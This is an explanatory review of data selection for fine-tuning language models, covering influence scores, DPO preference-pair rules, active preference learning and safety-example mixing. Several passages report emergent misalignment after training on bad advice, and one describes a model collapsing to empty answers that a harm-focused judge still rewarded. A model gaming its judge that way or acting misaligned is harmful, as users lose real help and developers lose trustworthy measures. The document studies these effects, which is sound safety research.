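Published methods differ in how they represent examples and in how they use similarities to select them, so it's hard to tell which part produces a gain. Nayak and colleagues varied the two separately, selecting from a pool of about 198,000 Tülu 2 examples to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for five target tasks.

Each representation was tested by ranking the pool by distance from the target, cutting the ranking into ten bands and training on 500 examples from each band. The loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance only when the ranking used LESS gradients. With RDS+ or text similarity, the furthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss. LESS gradients also gave the best test scores on three of the five tasks when the budget varied.

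The selection rule mattered too. LESS's original rule takes the candidates with the highest scores overall, which may all resemble the same few target examples, and it did consistently badly. A round-robin rule, which takes the closest remaining candidate to each target example in turn, worked best at small budgets.

Random choice was weakest at small budgets and caught up as the budget grew, often matching or beating popular methods. One simple reason is that a larger budget forces a ranking to include less relevant examples. Nayak and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the best possible subset of *B* examples can beat a random one by at most a constant times

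*C*<sub>d</sub> Δ *B*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> + Δ √(ln(1/*p*) / 2*B*) + *W*(pool, target) + *W*(best subset, target),

except with a probability of at most 2*p*. Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation, *C*<sub>d</sub> a constant that depends on it, and Δ the largest distance between examples. *W* measures how far one collection of examples would have to move to match another. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows, but the gap between pool and target remains, so targeting can help most when the pool looks unlike the task. As an explanation of the experiments the theorem is weak. With the 8,192 dimensions of a LESS gradient, doubling *B* reduces the first term by less than 0.01 per cent, although the dimension that matters in practice may be much lower.

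The ranking of methods also depended on the pool. When Nayak and colleagues switched to the Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ and text similarity matched or outperformed LESS gradients on the tests, and no selection rule had a consistent advantage. In some settings, even the best method did not improve on the model without fine-tuning.

Researchers have since applied the idea beyond supervised examples. For instance, *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine between gradients to choose problems for reinforcement learning.

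### When the target is good behaviour in general

Targeted selection works best when a few examples can represent the target behaviour. Nine questions can represent the task of answering from a passage, but finding nine examples that together represent honesty, helpfulness and caution is much harder.

The last row of the Tülu 3 table shows that a broad target can fail. Ivison and colleagues used prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests to chatbots, as a general-purpose target. The resulting model had the highest AlpacaEval score, but it scored more than 7 points below random choice on average, with large losses on reading and on languages other than English. A developer who looked only at the judge's preferences would have missed these losses. The same target had worked well with the Tülu 2 pool, where the model averaged 50.4, against 47.5 for balanced random choice.

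Choosing examples this way is difficult partly because different kinds of good behaviour can push the weights in conflicting directions. Suppose refusing harmful requests has the gradient (1, 0) and answering harmless ones has (−0.8, 0.6). If the target is their average, (0.1, 0.3), a perfect example of either behaviour has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. An example that matches the average scores 1 but does little for either behaviour. LESS can avoid this by scoring examples against each behaviour separately, provided that the developer has already divided good behaviour into the right parts. If the target is a broad sample of the pool, its average gradient mostly reflects what the examples have in common. This may partly explain why LESS did poorly in the six-method comparison, where its target was 1,000 random examples.

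Xia and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses that matter more for broad behaviour. A lower loss on the target answers doesn't always mean better performance, especially when answers are long. The score also treats examples as independent, so two copies of one good example both rank highly even though the second adds little.

The wording of the target can also skew influence scores. Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model about revenge, and its answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training examples about topics like legal terms and tax relief. The researchers then replaced the answer with a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to "evil" conduct, and estimated each example's influence on how strongly the model's state pointed in that direction. The most influential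 examples now concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

They tested both versions on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Removing the examples that ranked highest for the "evil" direction changed the retrained model's behaviour more reliably than removing those that ranked highest by standard influence. A shortcut that only measures how far the model's internal state on each example points in the "evil" direction took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with about 20 minutes for standard influence. The shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training data, such as maths mistakes, was unlike the test.

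Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *DATE-LM*. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested whether attribution methods, which trace behaviour to training examples, could find them. The methods performed substantially worse when the data also included safe examples that looked similar, such as refusals of toxic requests. This is a serious weakness for curating safety data, because the best safety examples and the most harmful ones often share a prompt. On some tasks, a language model used as an ordinary classifier matched or outperformed the attribution methods.

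### Which bad advice does the damage

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), from the open language model research group EleutherAI, is the most detailed test of influence scores on misalignment. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier experiments had mostly treated the bad examples as interchangeable, which implies that removing any fifth of them would have about the same effect.

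The researchers used three datasets of wrong advice, one each on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples in each. Most experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. After one pass through the wrong advice, the model answered 44 unrelated questions ten times each. Some were about what it would do as ruler of the world, and others were about emergencies, such as a child who might have swallowed a battery. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before training on the wrong advice, more than 95 per cent of the model's answers were rated as aligned.

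To calculate influence, Paulo and colleagues needed a φ that captured misalignment in general. They weighted each of the misaligned model's own answers by its rating minus the average rating for the same question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore contributed with opposite signs, and whatever they had in common, such as being written in English, largely cancelled out. This is a sensible way to handle a broad target. They computed the scores with EK-FAC and with the simpler cosine method, which gave similar but slightly weaker results.

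They then removed a fifth of the examples, 1,180 of them, and retrained. Each condition had 12 runs, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by how confident it was. The results for career advice were:

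| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The random control makes this result convincing. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, so the changes must come from which examples the researchers removed. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant hardly changed the results. Removing the least influential examples made the model more misaligned even though it was trained on less bad advice, apparently because these milder examples had been diluting the effect of the rest.

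The filter is a poor remedy, since the misalignment rate is still 40 per cent. Choosing among the examples can't make the model safe when all of them are bad.

#### Training on one band at a time

Removing examples from the ends of a ranking doesn't test the middle, so Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, cut the list into ten bins of about 590, and trained a separate set of models on each bin. Compared with a random tenth of the examples, the most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential bin lowered it by about 20. The rate generally fell with influence across the whole range, though not at every step. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar trend, mostly with a shallower slope.

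Fine-tuning on a random 5 per cent of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all 5,900. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 per cent depending on which 5 per cent the researchers chose. Therefore, when every example in the pool is bad, neither selecting at random nor using fewer examples protects against misalignment.

Examples differ partly in how well they teach the bad advice itself. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent after training on all the examples. Some examples may therefore have had low influence because they taught the model little overall, rather than because their effect was limited to career advice.

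#### What the influential examples have in common

A reader can see some of the differences. One of the most influential examples advises someone returning to work after three years away to say they were undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home-renovation programmes. Among the least influential is a reply that recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience, which is unhelpful but not seriously harmful.

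Paulo and colleagues had a language model grade the examples for qualities such as wrongness, potential harm, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but choosing examples by these grades changed misalignment less than choosing by influence did. An example's length and loss predicted very little of its influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

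This is evidence against hand selection, although the study did not include human readers. An expert would probably notice the outrageous advice, but the grades suggest that recognisable qualities don't explain the whole ranking. WildGuard's limited success also suggests this, but its confidence scores weren't designed to rank examples that are all harmful, and a classifier built for that purpose might do better.

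WildGuard did much better when the set was half good advice and half bad. Given one good and one bad example drawn at random, it would rank the bad one as more harmful 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.71 per cent for EK-FAC influence. Yet removing the top fifth by influence left a slightly less misaligned model than removing the top fifth by WildGuard, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice. Training on only the safest fifth by either ranking produced no misalignment, while training on a random fifth still produced some. A classifier is therefore good enough to separate bad advice from good, and influence scores mainly add information about which bad examples affect the model most.

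The researchers calculated influence from the same questions that they used to measure misalignment, which is a possible objection. When they calculated it from only half of the questions and tested on all of them, the pattern was almost the same. Influence scores based on one type of question also predicted behaviour on the other types.

#### Different models, different examples

The researchers repeated the removal experiment, using the cosine method, on ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of examples always left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth did. For most models, the gap was larger than with WildGuard.

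Those examples differed from model to model. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the difference between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's training data with another model's scores, the effect was generally weaker than with Olmo's own. Scores from models in the same family were not clearly better substitutes.

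Xia and colleagues had found something similar for ordinary tasks. Examples chosen with Llama 2 also worked well for training Mistral, but those chosen with the much weaker Pythia models mostly did no better than random examples for training Llama 2. Any fixed list of the best or worst examples, whether chosen by a person or a program, may therefore need retesting when the developer changes the model.

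## Choosing preference pairs

Developers have more ways to select preference pairs than supervised examples. They can base the choice on the better response, the worse one, or the gap between the two. Most published rules use the gap, but some select pairs with a large gap and others select pairs with a small one.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward gap

Researchers call the better response in a pair the chosen one and the worse the rejected one. For a prompt *x* with chosen response *y*<sub>w</sub> and rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>, the DPO loss is

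−log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)] ).

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response. π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. The logarithm of their ratio starts at zero and rises as the model gives a response a higher probability than the reference does. The constant β scales this logarithm, so with a smaller β the model has to move further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the result into the model's implied probability that the chosen response is better.

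The quantity *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)] is the implicit reward, because it does the job that a separate reward model's score does in older methods. The implicit reward gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's:

Δ = *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>).

The loss is then −log σ(Δ), and its gradient is

−β σ(−Δ) [∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) − ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)].

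The bracket gives the direction of the push, and the weight σ(−Δ) determines how strong it is.

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. The partly trained model gives them −105 and −115. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the gap is 2. The table compares this pair with a closer one, and with the same pair after an annotator has swapped the labels.

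| Pair | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Gap | Loss | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Close | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Clear, labels swapped | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The close pair has almost four times the weight of the clear one because the model hasn't yet learned to separate its two responses. The mislabelled pair has more than seven times the weight of the clear one, and it trains the model to prefer the worse response. A rule that ranks pairs by loss or by gap therefore groups mislabelled pairs with hard pairs that are labelled correctly.

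The gradient also depends on the terms in the bracket, which almost cancel when the two responses are nearly identical. The model learns little from such a pair despite its small gap. Every gap is also zero before preference training begins, so a rule based on the gap requires a model that has already had some preference training.

Doubtful labels are common. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model rated the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. But one of the four, UltraFeedback, takes its preferences from GPT-4's grades, and its makers reported that people agreed with the grades only 59 to 68 per cent of the time.

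### Large gaps, small gaps and the middle

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues for choosing pairs with large reward gaps because of these errors. It treats each label as the true difference in reward plus a random error, which can reverse the label when the true difference is small. Over a whole dataset, such errors make preferences look weaker than they are and shrink the fitted weights towards zero. Pairs with a large measured gap rarely have reversed labels, and their errors tend to favour the chosen response. This pushes the weights back up but can push them too far, so the method needs early stopping or some other restraint.

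Deng and colleagues estimate each gap twice, once with an external reward model and once from the implicit rewards of a small model trained on a random sample of the pairs. They turn each estimate into a rough probability that the label is right and combine the two:

*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Two estimates of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair ranks high only if neither estimate is low. Training on the top tenth of UltraFeedback gave scores 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on all of it. That comparison doesn't show how a random tenth would have done.

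Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also discard pairs with high loss, but because they think some pairs are too hard for a given model. They trained six models on random halves of the data, measured each pair's loss with models that had not seen it, and kept roughly the half with the lowest loss. This raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 per cent compared with ordinary DPO on every pair. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them in order of difficulty, so the benefit came mostly from leaving out the hard ones.

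Two findings support their explanation. The order in which models learned to rank 300 held-out pairs was very similar across models and training subsets, so a pair's difficulty does not depend only on the training run. And when Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs ordered from easy to hard, the 3-billion-parameter model performed best after 64 per cent of them and the 14-billion-parameter model after 81 per cent. They also tried to rule out wrong labels by flipping the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs, which did not help. This test is weak because flipping them all would create more errors than it corrected unless more than half of those pairs were mislabelled.

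Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use the opposite rule in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, because those have the largest gradient weights. Their argument assumes that no gap is negative, but they rank pairs by the signed value, so the pairs most likely to be mislabeled come first. If the scoring model scored the rejected response higher in 20% of pairs, all the selected pairs would come from that 20%.

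The rule nevertheless beat random choice. Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with a preference-trained Llama 3 model. They then used each subset to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant with DPO. They also trained a small reward model on each subset and tested how well it picked the better of two responses. Both columns of scores are percentages.

| Pool | DPO win rate: random 10% | Smallest gaps 10% | All pairs | Reward-model accuracy: random 10% | Smallest gaps 10% | All pairs |
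|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Before DPO, the assistant's win rate was 2.6 per cent. Training on a random tenth of the pairs raised it by 14 to 17 points, and choosing the pairs instead of drawing them at random added about one more point. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 18 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain from selection is not convincing on any single pool, although selected pairs beat random ones on all four. Selection had a larger advantage over random choice in training reward models.

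Applying the small-gap rule also took time. Scoring the Skywork pairs, selecting a tenth and training on it took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on a random tenth would have taken about 13 minutes.

The reward-model test scores safety and reasoning separately. On safety questions, the models trained on small-gap pairs beat those trained on random pairs by 2.5 to 6.6 points. On reasoning questions, they did worse than the random-pair models for three of the four pools. The safety result is encouraging, but recognising a safe answer is easier than reliably giving one, and Qi and colleagues did not test whether their assistants complied with harmful requests.

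People supplied the preferences in both SHP and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless dialogue, which was used in a further test. On Anthropic's data, the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps gave a reward-model accuracy of 70.5 per cent, compared with 68.0 for a random tenth and 71.1 for all the pairs. A model selected the pairs in both cases, so these results don't test whether experts can pick the best pairs by reading them.

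Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the pairs with medium influence scores. They computed these scores for 5,000 pairs from the dot product of gradients, then split the pairs into thirds. Continued training on the least influential third made the model worse at separating the preferred response from the rejected one in held-out pairs. Training on the most influential third greatly widened the gap between responses in a few pairs at the expense of many others, while training on the middle third gave steady improvement.

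Computing exact influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with only a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with two scores that took five minutes to compute. One is the implicit reward gap, and the other is the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on a separate validation set. They keep a pair only if both its scores fall in the middle range. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval against each model before DPO. All the subsets for a given model have the same number of pairs.

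| Model | Share kept | Random | GPT-4's grades | Reward model | Middle of both scores | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 63.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 73.5 |

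These gains over random choice, between 7 and 12 points, are the largest for any of the four rules. Filtering with an ordinary reward model also beat random choice for every model, by about 3 to 8 points. However, the middle rule uses extra information, because Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of UltraFeedback as the validation set and first train on all the remaining pairs to get the scores. A fairer comparison might have used that extra computation to train the random baseline for longer.

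They also trained models on only the pairs that the rule had dropped. For Llama, this gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent, so even the dropped pairs improved the starting model. Training on all pairs gave a higher win rate, 78.4 per cent, partly because the dropped pairs made up only 36 per cent of the training set.

### How opposite rules can each report gains

A pair's loss falls as its gap grows, so for a single scoring model the hardest pairs and the pairs with the smallest gaps are the same pairs. Qi and colleagues therefore keep what Gao and colleagues throw away, at least on paper. The four experiments differ in almost everything else:

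| Rule | Share kept | Model that supplies the score | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng: largest gaps | 10% | Reward model and a small DPO model | All pairs |
| Gao: lowest loss | About 50–60% | Models trained on half the pairs | All pairs |
| Qi: smallest gaps | 10% | A separate, finished DPO model | Random 10% and all pairs |
| Zhang: middle range | 52–64% | The model being trained, and a copy trained on validation pairs | Random subset and all pairs |

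The last column matters most, because a random subset sometimes beats the full dataset. A random tenth of Skywork gave a higher win rate than all of Skywork, and a random half or so of UltraFeedback beat the full set for two of the Pythia models. Some of the gain that Deng and Gao report over the full set could therefore come from training on fewer pairs.

"Gap" also refers to different measurements. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps were only weakly related to those from an external reward model. Many pairs had a large gap by one measure and a negative one by the other. A pair that is easy for a finished DPO model may also be hard for the model in training, so two rules with opposite names could select many of the same pairs.

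Where the measurements agree, two of the rules are compatible. The largest tenth of the gaps lies inside the easiest half, so Deng and Gao mostly differ over how much else to keep. Both rules are harder to reconcile with the small-gap rule, though label noise probably explains part of the conflict. If the labels are reliable, a small gap usually marks something the model has yet to learn, but in a noisy pool it may mark an error. Even under the small-gap rule, reward-model accuracy fell from 70.6 to 62.8 per cent when Qi and colleagues kept the smallest 5 per cent of the gaps in SHP instead of the smallest 10 per cent. Without a random 5 per cent for comparison, it's unclear how much of the fall came from bad labels and how much from having fewer pairs.

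In the one partial head-to-head comparison, Qi and colleagues included a method that they attribute to Gao and colleagues. When it selected 10 per cent of the pairs, it did no better than random choice in DPO on any of the four pools. They describe the method as favouring large margins and low reward uncertainty, which doesn't closely match the original. The original also keeps about half the pairs, so the test may have put the method at a disadvantage. In the reward-model experiments, the method did beat random choice on all four pools.

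### Active selection while the model trains

All four rules choose from a fixed pool, whereas in online DPO the model writes new responses during training. A judge labels pairs of these responses, and the model trains on the labelled pairs. Because labels take time or money, researchers have tried requesting them only for the most informative pairs, an approach called active preference learning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random choice under the same labelling budget.

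Their active method first selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by how low a probability it assigns to its own responses. From those prompts, the method then takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The pairs have not been labelled yet, so the difference can be in either direction. The random method draws pairs uniformly.

Oh and colleagues tested harmlessness and helpfulness on Anthropic's dialogue data and instruction following on UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran each method three times per combination. They recorded the win rate against the model before DPO, and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check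 that the model hadn't lost ability.

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations: 6 of 12 on harmlessness, 5 of 6 on helpfulness and 6 of 9 on instruction following. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 27 tosses about one time in eight, so the overall count shows no clear advantage for random choice, and none for active selection. Some of the individual results are below, with win rates in per cent and capability changes in percentage points.

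| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
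| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6 | 61.5 | −9.44 | −9.50 |

The results with GPT-5 judges are the most informative because the runs varied much less. Random selection beat active selection in all six of those comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. With Qwen2.5 7B, active selection scored between 49.0 and 51.6 per cent for all three sizes of judge, so by this measure it hardly improved the model.

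Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random choice, mostly because of the extra responses and scoring. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

Active selection's best result was preventing a collapse in capability. On the harmlessness task with the Beaver judge, Gemma 2B's capability fell by 9.55 points on average after random selection and rose by 0.06 after active selection. The random-selection results had a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, roughly what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce, so the difference may be one collapse in three runs versus none in three. Both Gemma and Llama had similar collapses after random selection with the DeBERTa judge.

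In one such collapse, a logged run with Gemma and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and every sampled response was empty from step 500. The win rate meanwhile rose above 70 per cent. A judge that scores mainly on harm can rate an empty answer above a real one, because an empty answer is harmless. GPT-5-mini's instructions also covered helpfulness, which may be why none of the harmlessness averages with that judge showed a loss of ability.

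Active selection did not reliably protect against collapse on instruction following. With Llama and DeBERTa, it collapsed, losing 9.42 points, while random choice gained 1.11. With the Skywork judge, both methods lost more than 9 points on average for both Qwen3 and Gemma. It is safest to conclude that collapse depends mostly on the judge and the model, and that active selection sometimes avoids it.

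Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because the model's own responses are already varied and relevant. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They tried only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their harmlessness scores record which responses judges preferred, so they don't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### The quality of the chosen response

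A rule that compares two responses can overlook how good the better one is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show why this matters. If a model fits the DPO loss perfectly, and chosen and rejected responses come from independent distributions π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>, the trained model is

π<sub>DPO</sub>(*y* | *x*) ∝ [π<sub>w</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>l</sub>(*y* | *x*)]<sup>1/β</sup> π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*).

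The model moves towards responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Making a bad rejected response even worse mostly changes the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency for bad responses, so it has little effect on good ones.

To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses, with three runs each. On UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and used progressively better chosen responses, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

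They then separated the quality of the chosen response from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Large-gap pairs at first seemed to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but their chosen responses were also better. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Large-gap rules may therefore succeed largely because they select pairs with better chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone scored 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO on the best and worst.

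These experiments hold the prompts fixed and vary the responses, so they don't compare a selected subset of pairs with a random one. Pan and colleagues cite a related result that pairing the best response with a randomly chosen one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Random choice may therefore be good enough for the rejected response, though not for the chosen one. A reward model defined quality here and another model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the results may partly reflect preferences the two models share.

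### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a dataset called UltraMix. They drew on five open preference datasets, the best of which was TuluDPO, from the Tülu 3 project. They used a judge model to grade every prompt for quality and difficulty, and a reward model to score both responses. The first version kept well-written prompts whose chosen response outscored the rejected one and passed a minimum score. A Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it averaged with TuluDPO.

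This version had gaps in its coverage and was weak on coding, harder maths and instruction following, so the researchers added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly lower-quality prompts. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than TuluDPO. All eight models they tested scored higher on average with UltraMix than with TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

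The results tables compare UltraMix with the complete datasets and with partial versions of its own recipe, but not with a random subset of 190,000 pairs from the same five datasets. A random 70 per cent of TuluDPO would probably score close to the whole, so UltraMix would likely keep some of its gain over a random subset. A more serious problem is that Djuhera and colleagues used the same benchmarks to revise the recipe and to report its results.

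Partial curation can easily fail. On the Llama model, filtering by prompt quality alone gave an average of 53.29, and filtering by reward alone gave 51.74, both below unfiltered TuluDPO. But within each of the five datasets, removing only the pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response higher raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points on both models tested. Wrongly ordered pairs seem to hurt performance, as their large gradient weights would suggest.

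Thirteen of the 14 benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following, and the other, TruthfulQA, tests for common misconceptions. For the Llama model, UltraMix's largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, where UltraMix scored 63.3 and TuluDPO 56.8.

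## Choosing safety examples to add

Developers often take an assistant that already declines harmful requests and fine-tune it for a narrower job. This can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, trained a Llama 3 assistant on school maths problems and tested it throughout on harmful requests, many of them disguised to avoid a refusal. It gave unsafe answers to 10.5 per cent of these requests before the training and 22.9 per cent by the end.

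The damage depends partly on the learning rate. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three assistants on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate weakened refusals much more in most cases, but it also usually gave higher task scores, so developers have a good reason to choose it.

The usual remedy is to mix some safety examples into the task data. It matters whether the training set contains any safety examples at all, and it may also matter which ones. As with LIMA's 30 added dialogues, separating these two effects takes three models: one trained without safety examples, one with selected ones and one with the same number of random ones. The results show how much of the gain random choice already provides:

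share = (*H*(none) − *H*(random)) / (*H*(none) − *H*(selected)).

Here *H* is any measure of harmful behaviour. A share of 75 per cent means random examples reduce *H* three-quarters as much as the selected ones do.

### How far random safety examples go

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. They took the safety examples from a pool of 2,483 and repeated the random draw ten times. Their most reliable selection method keeps only refusals of harmful requests and takes equal numbers from each category of harm, so unlike a random draw, it can't miss a rare category. One model scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and another classified whether attacks had succeeded.

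Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37, and Pham and colleagues estimate that the attack success rate was about 58 per cent.

| Examples added | Harm, random | Harm, selected | Random's share | Attacks, random (%) | Attacks, selected (%) | Random's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 70% | 50.7 | 46.9 | 66% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 68% | 38.7 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 75% | 27.4 | 20.4 | 81% |
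| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% | 14.4 | 11.9 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 98% | 8.7 | 7.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 98% | 7.1 | 6.3 | 98% |

Random choice gave about two-thirds of the gain at the smallest budget and nearly all of it at 500 examples. The difference at 150 examples is probably real, since the error ranges for the two methods don't overlap on either measure, though they do overlap at 500.

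A developer would need about 205 random examples to match 150 selected ones on either measure, based on interpolation between the rows. The 55 extra examples would add less than 0.3 per cent to the training data.

At 150 examples, balancing the categories lowered the harm score from 1.48 to 1.32, and keeping only refusals lowered it further to 1.19. Neither step needs an expert, since a language model assigned the categories and a classifier identified the refusals. Keeping only refusals helps because a "safety" pool can contain many examples unrelated to safety. In one example from this pool, a user asks the assistant to demonstrate how to cook something, and the assistant agrees.

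According to the paper's abstract, adding 0.05 per cent more data reduces harm by up to 41 per cent. The 41 per cent figure matches the result of a different selection method, which scored 1.39 with 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5 per cent of 20,000, not the 0.05 per cent stated. With 150 examples the same method scored 1.44, hardly better than random choice, so its result at 100 was probably due to luck.

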